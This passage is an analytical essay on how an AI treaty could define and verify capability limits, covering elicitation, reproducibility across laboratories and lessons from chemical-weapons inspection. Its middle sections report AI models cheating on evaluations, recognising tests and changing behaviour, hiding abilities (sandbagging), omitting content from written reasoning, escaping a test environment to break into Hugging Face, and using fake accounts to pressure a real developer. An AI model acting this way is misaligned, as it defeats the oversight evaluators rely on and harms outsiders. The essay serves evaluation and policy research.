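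Hacking is the easy case because testers can closely imitate the forbidden act on a practice network. They can't safely do the same for a ban on models that give a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, so they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work or studies that compare people who have the model with people who have only an internet search. A model may answer every written question correctly and still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience. The guide also warns that automatic marking tempts evaluators to measure whatever a computer can mark easily.

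So far, governments have agreed on the least contentious part of the subject. Their guide does not cover interpreting results, measuring how much a model helps human users, or testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It says that many of its practices also apply to AI agents, which act over many steps with tools, but it omits most of what is special about testing them. A capability limit would depend heavily on all of these missing topics.

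### Elicitation belongs in the legal text

Even a perfect set of practice networks would leave "able to" undefined, because the same model does better or worse depending on how hard someone tries to get results out of it. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and a way to plan, remains a key factor in what the best systems can do, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government guide adds that a model usually scores higher when testers let it reason for longer, and warns that the same model may perform noticeably differently when hosted by two companies, for example because one has compressed it.

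Test conditions also change for reasons unrelated to measurement. UK AISI used to give agents internet access in its hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. After agents used that access against real people, AISI tightened the controls, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Scores from before and after the change come from different tests, even if the tasks are identical.

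The number of attempts shows how much a drafter can leave open by accident. Suppose the limit is half of all tasks, the tasks are equally hard, and the model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability $q$. With $k$ attempts per task, the model sits exactly at the limit when

$$q = 1-0.5^{1/k}.$$

| Attempts allowed per task | Success rate per attempt that reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
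| 5 | 13% |
| 50 | 1.4% |
| 500 | 0.14% |

A model that "can solve half the tasks" may succeed every other time or only once in about 720 tries, depending on how many attempts the test allows. The right number of attempts depends on the danger. A hacker knows at once whether he is in and may lose very little by failing, so 50 attempts is realistic. A novice with 50 recipes for a pathogen, one of them correct, cannot tell which one it is. A test that gave the model credit for the one correct recipe would exaggerate the danger.

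Safeguards raise a similar problem. Developers train and filter their models to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI tested the models on Zero Energy with those protections off. That suits a ban on building a capable model. Under a ban on deploying one, a state could argue that testers should leave the protections on, because the public will use the model in that form. But protections sometimes fail. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, puts the chance that one attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4 percent. If attempts were independent, someone making 50 of them would succeed at least once about half the time. They are probably not independent, but a rule about protected models still has to specify a number of attempts.

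Extra training is the hardest item to define. A short course of training can bring out an ability that a model already has, but a long enough course will teach it a new one, and the inspector will then have created the forbidden model. Because no sharp line separates bringing out an ability from teaching one, a treaty can only set a limit, such as a small fraction of the computation used to train the original model, and forbid training on the tasks in the test.

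A usable clause might read like this:

> A model exceeds the limit if it completes more than half of a fresh set of tasks when a team of up to ten people tests it for 30 days. The team turns safeguards off, gives the model five attempts per task, uses tools from the agency's published list, and may train the model further with at most 0.1 percent of the computation that went into building it.

The numbers are invented and the sentence is clumsy, but a lawyer could apply it. However, a real attacker won't stop after 30 days, so a model can pass the test and still be dangerous. A developer who knows the test procedure can also aim for a score just below the limit. The drafters would therefore have to set the limit lower than the ability they fear.

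### An inspector with better tools

Suppose a company honestly tests its new model in March, and the model completes 35 percent of the tasks. The treaty's limit is 50 percent, so the company releases it. Over the summer, somebody invents better scaffolding. In November, treaty inspectors use it to test the same unchanged model, which now completes 70 percent. Has the company's government broken the treaty?

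If "able to" covers anything that any tester could ever bring out, then there has been a violation, and it began in March, when nobody could have known of it. There is a serious argument for this reading. The danger doesn't depend on what the developer knew, since anyone with a copy of the model can use the new scaffolding too. A strict rule also gives developers a reason to test hard. Under a softer rule, the easiest defence would be "we never saw it do that", which an accuser would find very difficult to disprove.

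But no government could then know whether it was complying. Any improvement in scaffolding, anywhere in the world, might suddenly put lawful models in violation. A rival could even develop better tools in private and choose when to reveal them. States are unlikely to sign a treaty on those terms, or to stay in it for long.

The clause above avoids this if it refers to the agency's list of tools in force when the company released the model. The government would then have done nothing wrong, but a model that scores 70 would legally stay in use, which the treaty exists to prevent.

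It seems better to ask separately whether the model may stay in use and whether the government is at fault. The score of 70 is enough to decide the first question. From the day the government learns the result, it must have the model withdrawn or restricted, and it breaks the treaty if it doesn't. The second question depends on the company's records from March, which show whether it ran the required tests with the tools then on the list. This arrangement fails if the company has published the model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies. A treaty might therefore require a model to score much further below the limit before that kind of release.

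### High scores and low scores

A high score supports a charge far better than a low one clears a suspect, and a rough calculation gives a sense of the difference. Suppose inspectors think there is an even chance that a model has the forbidden ability. Their test brings the ability out 70 percent of the time when it is there, and a model without it passes 2 percent of the time through some flaw in the test. After a pass, the probability that the model has the ability is

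$$\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.02}\approx 97 \text{ percent.}$$

After a fail, the probability that the model is over the limit is $0.30/(0.30+0.98)$, or about 23 percent. A pass makes it nearly certain that the model is over the limit.

But a pass is such strong evidence only if the test has few flaws. If flaws let 15 percent of incapable models through instead of 2 percent, a pass would raise the probability that the model is capable only to about 82 percent. The test also has to measure the forbidden task. Even on a flawless test, a perfect score on written biology questions is evidence only of the ability to answer such questions. Where the limit is a success rate, such as half of all tasks, one clean success shows only that the rate isn't zero.

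| Cause of error | Effect on the score | What testers can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers leaked into the model's training data | Raises it | Write new tasks and keep them private |
| The model cheats | Raises it | Cut off the internet, read the transcripts |
| The grader is lenient | Raises it | Compare a sample with human marks |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Lowers it | Switch off the safeguards |
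| The testers elicit weakly | Lowers it | Allow more time, better tools, extra training |
| The testers have a degraded copy of the model | Lowers it | Compare with the developer's published scores |
| The model underperforms deliberately | Lowers it | Use extra training to bring out hidden ability |
| The model recognises the test | Either | Compare with behaviour in real use |

An accuser relying on a high score has to rule out the first three causes, while an accused state relying on a low score has to rule out the next four. The accused state's task is harder because nobody can show that they have tried every way to get a higher score.

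### Cheating

AISI counts as cheating any action outside a task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut. In its hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden "flag" within set limits. In July 2026, AISI reported that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it had checked cheated on some of their 475 runs, at rates from 7.8 to 14.1 percent. They searched the web for answers, got around the test environment's restrictions and probed the test software (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, so a tester can't rely on asking. AISI has people review the runs for the scores it publishes, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子 2026), a Chinese news account of the study.

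Those rates count attempts to cheat and don't show how much cheating adds to a score. Kouremetis (2026) measured this in *Every Model Cheats*, a summary of research at the security company Dreadnode. The study ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average. Without the passes that involved cheating, the figure was 26.1 percent. If a treaty set the limit at 30 percent, the average model would exceed it on its raw score but not on its audited score.

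Neither figure exactly measures the model's real ability. A model that looked up an answer might have solved the task on its own, so 26.1 percent is closer to a minimum. To find the true figure, an agency has to rerun the cheated tasks with the shortcut removed.

The sternest instructions not to cheat cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and some models cheated more after a warning than before. Kouremetis also notes that earlier audits found far less cheating. The US standards agency NIST, for example, found it in 0.3 percent of the logs from one well-known set of hacking tasks. The models and the auditing methods differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is real. A treaty agency would have to audit its own runs because it couldn't rely on the cheating rate from someone else's audit.

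It also couldn't apply a standard discount to every model, because the tendency to cheat varies widely, even among models from one company. Gray Swan's test of 20 models measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the share was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Among Google's models, it was 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures wouldn't transfer directly to a hacking test, because the scenarios are ordinary jobs. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

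In a hacking test, though, some kinds of cheating are evidence of the forbidden ability. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Any answer they found would be worthless as a test result, but the break-in was better evidence of whether they could get into a defended network than anything on a practice network. An agency should therefore record how a model cheated as well as whether it did, because finding a published solution on the web, unlike breaking into the machine that holds the answers, shows almost nothing about hacking ability.

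### Models that know they are being tested

Models now commonly recognise tests. In one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to near the American level within a few months. The research lab behind that finding examined models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The problem would therefore affect tests of models on both sides of a treaty.

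Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, as opposed to only considering it. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 percent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the effect. This is the right objection for a treaty, because a test score that is 10 points too low needs the opposite correction from one that is 10 points too high, and the 43 percent figure doesn't show which correction is needed.

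Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models facing comparable decisions in real use. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure shifted its results substantially, up if the description was right and down if it was wrong.

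A smaller experiment fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 percent without it and 53 percent with it. The added line told the model roughly what the test was about, which is the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's experiment. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

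All of these experiments measured how models behave, and a model that guesses its behaviour is being tested may try to behave well. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score looks safest, so a model might hold back to look safe, or a government might have trained it to hold back. The government's motive is more obvious in a treaty dispute, because a cheating state needs a low score.

Detecting hidden abilities is difficult. In a 2025 exercise reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team of AISI researchers prepared a set of models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify them. Extra training consistently brought out the hidden ability, even with a single correct example to learn from, but it sometimes improved the honest models as well. These results are a strong reason for the treaty to allow inspectors some extra training but also to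 cap it, since an honest model that improves after training may look like one that had been holding back.

Testers can also read what a model writes as it works and look for signs that it is holding back or has recognised the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Some models can now solve fairly hard problems without writing out any steps, and can leave particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though the tests don't show how often they would do this unprompted. Still, a low score with an innocent-looking transcript is weaker evidence of compliance than it used to be. An agency that gets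 a low score would do better to report that it "did not find the ability under protocol P" than that the model lacks it.

### OpenAI, the Midas Project and a disputed condition

A dispute in California shows how an argument over such a rule can go, even without rival governments. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

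In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without extra safeguards that the framework required at that level to guard against an AI that deceives its operators or hides its abilities.

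OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if high cybersecurity capability came together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability and that it was confident it had complied with the law. It based this on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, having acknowledged that it did not yet have a definitive test of long-range autonomy. The Midas Project doubted that proxies could settle the point. The exchange produced no ruling, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when reporters asked that month.

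The first disagreement was over whether the framework's wording required one condition or two. Careful drafting can prevent such disagreements. OpenAI's complaint of ambiguity was not very persuasive because OpenAI had written the framework itself, but the parties to a treaty would write the text together, so no single party could be blamed for an unclear sentence.

Clearer wording would not settle the second disagreement. Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, its defence depended on the model lacking an ability, and its evidence was a low score on substitute tests, which does not prove that the ability was absent. OpenAI assumed the higher level when it was uncertain about cybersecurity, but the lower one when it was uncertain about autonomy. A company can defend that choice, because the evidence on the two abilities may have differed. But a rule on which level to assume when the tests are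 inconclusive would have left much less to argue about.

### Forbidding acts instead

A treaty might avoid these difficulties by forbidding acts that others can observe instead of regulating abilities, so that its parties wouldn't have to agree on what a model could do. For example, it could ban releasing a model before an outside body has tested it, or letting an AI system attack someone else's computers.

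AISI's accident is a good test of the idea. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected file from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

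Experts still disagree about what the episode reveals. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A rule against attacking outsiders would make these disagreements irrelevant to whether a violation occurred, because the logs show what the model did and to whom. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

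A treaty that simply banned the act would also put the United Kingdom in breach here. An American company built the model, but a British government body was running it, with protections off, to make AI safer. The drafters would need an exception for accidents in testing, and a government caught carrying out a real attack would be quick to claim it.

The greater weakness of a ban on attacks is that it does nothing until somebody attacks. States would want a capability limit because some models may be too dangerous to exist, and a ban on attacks would miss a government that secretly builds such a model and keeps it in reserve. Many attacks are also hard to trace. A victim may know that an AI agent broke into its network without knowing who sent it.

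Procedural rules can expose a breach earlier, before anyone gets hurt. A duty to let an outside body test a model before release, or to report an incident within 72 hours, leaves dated records. Limits on the size of training runs work in a similar way. But a state can follow every procedure and still end up with a dangerous model, unless a bad test result leads to some consequence.

That consequence makes the score matter again, as SB 53 illustrates. The law already regulates conduct, since it punishes a company for not following its own plan, and no one disputed that OpenAI had released the model. The parties argued about the condition that triggered the duty, which was an ability of the model. The argument would have been much shorter if the framework had required the safeguards before release for any model that scored above a stated figure on a named test or had no valid score on it.

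A treaty could use the same form. A developer whose model reached a given score under a fixed protocol would take on a duty, and releasing the model without meeting that duty would be a violation. The accuser would need to prove only the score and the release. Developers could still tune their models to the protocol, so the agency would have to keep its tasks private and replace them often. This looks more workable than a ban on the ability itself for models that companies sell to the public. It would achieve nothing for a model that a government never releases, and a ban on building such a model would achieve little more unless inspectors could access and test it.

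## Repeating the test in a second laboratory

If a treaty attaches consequences to a test score, an accused government can run the same test and announce a different score. Whether the two scores conflict depends on how much results usually vary between competent laboratories that run the test honestly.

Measurement scientists distinguish reproducibility, the agreement between laboratories, from repeatability, the agreement between results when one laboratory runs the same test again under the same conditions. If $s_r$ is the standard deviation of repeat runs inside one laboratory, and $s_L$ is the standard deviation of the laboratories' own long-run averages, then single results from different laboratories scatter by

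$$s_R=\sqrt{s_r^2+s_L^2}.$$

Two such results will be within about $2.8\,s_R$ of each other 95 percent of the time. If $s_r$ is 1.5 points and $s_L$ is 4, honest laboratories could easily differ by up to 12 points. If each laboratory averages nine runs, its own scatter falls to 0.5 points, but the 95 percent limit on the difference only falls to about 11.

### Why the same model scores differently

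A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally picks each one at random according to probabilities it computes. Testers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs by three models on a well-known set of programming tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they counted.

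At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so every run should be identical, but Bjarnason and colleagues still found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text differs from there on. The company asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

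Engineers can fix this by forcing the additions into a fixed order. With the fix, all 1,000 answers were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that slows the model by about 34 percent on average. But a laboratory can apply the fix only to a model that it runs on its own machines. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models' cultural values, points out that companies that host models for others don't guarantee identical answers.

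A result can repeat exactly and still be inaccurate. A model that answers a question correctly 70 percent of the time with ordinary sampling scores 100 percent on it at temperature zero. A protocol therefore has to fix the temperature, and its drafters have to decide which figure they care about.

The company that serves a model can affect its test score far more than rounding does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, tested open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It ran them on its own machines, then through companies that sell access to them. On a test of using software tools, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 37 percent on the firm's machines and 22 percent through some of the sellers. On hard science questions, the worst sellers of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, got half the firm's own score or less because they cut answers off before the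 model had finished reasoning. Some sellers' copies also reasoned much less than others at the same nominal setting. Most sellers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the firm's own results, so the problem is avoidable.

Even the computer an AI agent works on affects its test result. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran the same programming test with six different allowances of computing resources, and agents scored 6 points higher with the largest than with the smallest. The gain came partly from fewer crashes and partly from agents solving problems they couldn't solve on a smaller machine. The second effect is awkward for a treaty because it is partly a real difference in ability.

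### Three joint exercises

The government testing network has tried joint tests three times, and the first is the closest to a proper reproducibility study. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), and the last column is calculated from them.

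| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation across laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| School maths, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 |

The institutes found the cause of the gap in their maths results by sharing code and reading each other's logs. They had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. The teams corrected both faults.

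On reading comprehension, the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. No team made a mistake. If a treaty had set the limit at 80, the Americans would have reported a violation and the other two teams would have cleared the model. The random error on the British and American scores was only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

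Three laboratories are too few for a reliable standard deviation, but the figures give an idea of how wide a guard band would have to be. To cover the disagreement between laboratories and keep false positives at 5 percent, a treaty would need a band of about 8 points for reading comprehension and about 1.5 points for the debugged maths test. Adding questions would hardly narrow either band.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, the network tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) explains that Japan reran the Japanese test and Australia reran the Mandarin one, each with a slightly different computing set-up. In a separate part on hacking, only the UK ran the model, so no second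 laboratory repeated the test.

This exercise produced better evidence about graders than about laboratories. An AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who spoke the language did the same. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI and human graders disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning. People also had difficulties. The Canadian team pointed out that a request to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, where the copyright had expired. The paper also lists as a limitation that its results rest on one run per language.

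The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks from two public sets. They agreed on a common starting set-up, with ten attempts per task, and each then changed different settings. The design shows which settings matter, but not how closely the three laboratories' results match.

Most of the changes made little difference to the average score, but results on individual tasks varied much more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report, reports that one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set on some attempts but not others. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

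A parallel set of tests, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, also used AI graders. They disagreed with human graders more often than in the second exercise, on about 23 percent of cases for one AI grader and 28 percent for the other. The AI graders were usually more lenient. If an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people tended to fail it, while some AI graders passed it. If all the disagreements ran in the same direction, switching from human to AI grading would change a score by more than 20 points.

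UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose and Model E hardly changed. The full report gives the opposite result, probably because somebody swapped two labels. This mistake is harmless in a research exercise, but in a compliance dispute it could lead to an accusation against the wrong model, and it could be found only by checking the logs.

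Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the documents from all three exercises to record what each member did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but according to the documents the lead institute ran them. The documents contain no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, though Adan and colleagues stress that the documents may be incomplete and that the countries may have preferred this division of work. Their main concern is who has authority over testing, but the division of work also matters for evidence, because a government that has only marked answers produced on another government's computers can vouch only for the marking.

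### The July 2026 rules

The guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026 addresses many of these faults. Its most important rule is that testers must keep the tasks they use to tune prompts and settings separate from those that produce the score. The guide calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the reported result.

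An agency that needed 320 independent tasks for its verdict would have to write between 1,070 and 1,600 in total if it followed those proportions, though the guide allows a smaller share for tuning when the whole set is large.

Evaluators should also keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, including the AI grader's logs. They should record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and every setting, and they should report results with a range of uncertainty. Two laboratories that disagree need these records to investigate why their results differ, as the Americans, British and Singaporeans did in 2024.

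The rules are less helpful on elicitation. The guide calls for every laboratory to grade answers in the same way, but it lets testers use different prompts for different models where needed to get the best performance from each. That is sensible advice for research, and it permits the same freedom that spread the reading comprehension scores over 9 points. A treaty protocol would have to fix the elicitation effort as well as the grading, and fill the guide's gaps on agents, human users and the interpretation of results.

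The network's members have also begun to discuss how much to publish. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute wants as much openness as possible, except for dangerous material such as test questions on chemical weapons. A second laboratory needs the tasks to repeat a test, but publishing them would let developers train their models on them. The obvious compromise is to share the tasks in confidence with a few approved laboratories, but the accused government's laboratory might not be one of them.

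### The United States tests Chinese models

The clearest example of one government testing a rival country's models is a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" when he announced the results.

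The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is more useful here because the two sides' numbers differ. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. The table compares some of CAISI's scores for V4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models V4 would equal by DeepSeek's figures.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
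|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
| Abstract puzzles, partly private | 46% | 63% |
| Rewriting software in another language, private | 44% | 60% |
| Hacking | 32% | 46% |

V4 keeps up on the public tests but falls behind on the private ones. Its training data may have included public test questions, in which case DeepSeek's figures overstate its ability. Another possible explanation is that the private tests involve long tasks using tools, and CAISI's agent software may suit American models better. Both could be true, and the published scores aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

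CAISI took sensible precautions. It chose its tests before seeing any results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave every model the same agent software and budget. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published science score to check that its copy of the model was working properly. Its assessments don't always favour the United States. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open model at its release, with hacking ability similar to that of an American model only four months older.

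Other good objections remain besides the possible bias in the agent software. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and it admits that its scores on one public programming test are lower than those others report. Its early estimate for another Chinese model, Kimi K3, rests on a single set of 41 hacking tasks, so a score near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 8 points. CAISI also belongs to a department whose head used CAISI's results to advertise American products.

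A government selling its own country's AI gains when foreign models score low, but in a treaty dispute it would need a high score to support a claim that another country had breached a capability limit. If CAISI does underestimate Chinese models, its tests would miss violations more often than they would report false ones.

No outside laboratory can repeat the whole evaluation, because some of the tasks are private. Anybody can download V4 and rerun the public tests, but the two sides nearly agree on those. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 together on a simulated network attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Because the test was joint, it doesn't show whether the two governments would have reached the same result separately.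 They are also close allies, so agreement from a Chinese laboratory would be much stronger evidence.

### Yellow rain

The United States once accused the Soviet Union's allies in Southeast Asia of using poison as a weapon, based on laboratory results that other laboratories could not confirm. Refugees from Laos had described planes releasing a yellow rain that made people sick and killed some of them. In September 1981 the Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that the Soviet allies were using trichothecenes, which are poisons made by moulds. The evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha, a specialist in these poisons at the University of Minnesota, had found three of them on the sample, at levels that officials thought too high to be natural.

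Mirocha later found the toxins in other samples, including blood and urine from people who said they had been attacked. But the US Army's chemical laboratory tested dozens of samples and could not confirm trichothecenes in any. British government chemists at Porton Down found none in their samples.

Meanwhile Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues examined the yellow spots. They were full of pollen, much of it emptied of its protein, as happens when bees digest it. Wild Asian honeybees leave their nests in large numbers and defecate together in flight, and Meselson's team was caught in one of these showers in Thailand in 1984. The moulds that produce the toxin also grow naturally on plants and food, so small traces of it can be present without a weapon.

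The accusers replied that the toxins might have broken down in the months before a sample reached a laboratory. They also argued that bees could explain the spots but not the illnesses, and that hundreds of refugees had told similar stories. American officials reported traces of the toxin on a Soviet gas mask from Afghanistan. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. In 2007 the researchers Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified files and argued that the witness and medical evidence still pointed to attacks of some kind.

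Decay explains some negative results, but it is a poor explanation for so many. Even if only one genuine sample in 20 still held detectable toxin, a laboratory that tested 60 genuine samples would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding no toxin. The accusers can reply that many of the samples were not genuine, since frightened people bring in whatever looks suspicious. That may be right, but it also makes the positive results weaker evidence, because they came from the same collection.

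This does not rule out an attack on the refugees. But Haig went public before a second laboratory had confirmed the result and before anyone had measured how much toxin occurs naturally in the region, so the government already had a public position to defend when that evidence arrived.

### How chemical inspectors use two laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much better procedure. At least two OPCW-approved laboratories must test any sample that inspectors send away for analysis.

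Laboratories qualify for the list through proficiency tests, which the OPCW holds about twice a year. Each laboratory receives samples that may contain chemicals relevant to the treaty and has about two weeks to identify them. It loses marks for missing a chemical but fails outright for reporting one that isn't there, so a false accusation counts as the worse mistake. To qualify, a laboratory needs top marks in at least two of three successive tests and no worse than the next grade in the other. It must keep taking the tests to stay on the list.

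When the OPCW sends laboratories samples from a real case, it includes control samples, some clean and others containing a known chemical. The analysts don't know which is which. If a laboratory finds poison in a clean sample, its other results are discredited.

The system faced a difficult test in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia. OPCW inspectors collected their own samples, and four laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that the Swiss laboratory involved had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug that he associated with Western armies. The head of the OPCW replied that the chemical, an ingredient of BZ, came from a control sample. He could say so with confidence because the organisation's own staff had prepared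 the sample and recorded its contents in advance.

The laboratories identified the chemical, but the OPCW's report did not name the country responsible. Agreement between laboratories strengthens a finding but does not make it an accusation.

An AI agency could copy much of this. It could send each candidate laboratory a set of reference models, some under the limit and some over it, and disqualify any laboratory that reported a lawful model as a violation. The set would have to be large, because a laboratory would need to clear 59 lawful models in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its false-positive rate is below 5 percent. In a real case, the agency could remove the names from the suspect model and two controls, one known to be well below the limit and one well above it, and send all three to the laboratory. If the laboratory misjudged either control, the agency would discard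 its verdict on the suspect. Blinding would be imperfect, because a model's style often reveals its maker, and the model itself may detect that it is being tested.

Requiring two laboratories to agree also means missing more violations. Suppose each flags 5 percent of lawful models and 90 percent of unlawful ones, and their errors are independent. Both would flag only 0.25 percent of lawful models, but they would also catch only 81 percent of unlawful ones. Any fault the laboratories share would weaken the protection against false accusations.

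Confirming a result in a second laboratory is easier in chemistry than in AI evaluation. A nerve agent has a fixed structure, and two instruments that work on different principles can identify it by comparison with a reference sample. Laboratories testing an AI model have to agree on a quantity that varies with how much effort each tester puts in.

### Proving which model the laboratory tested

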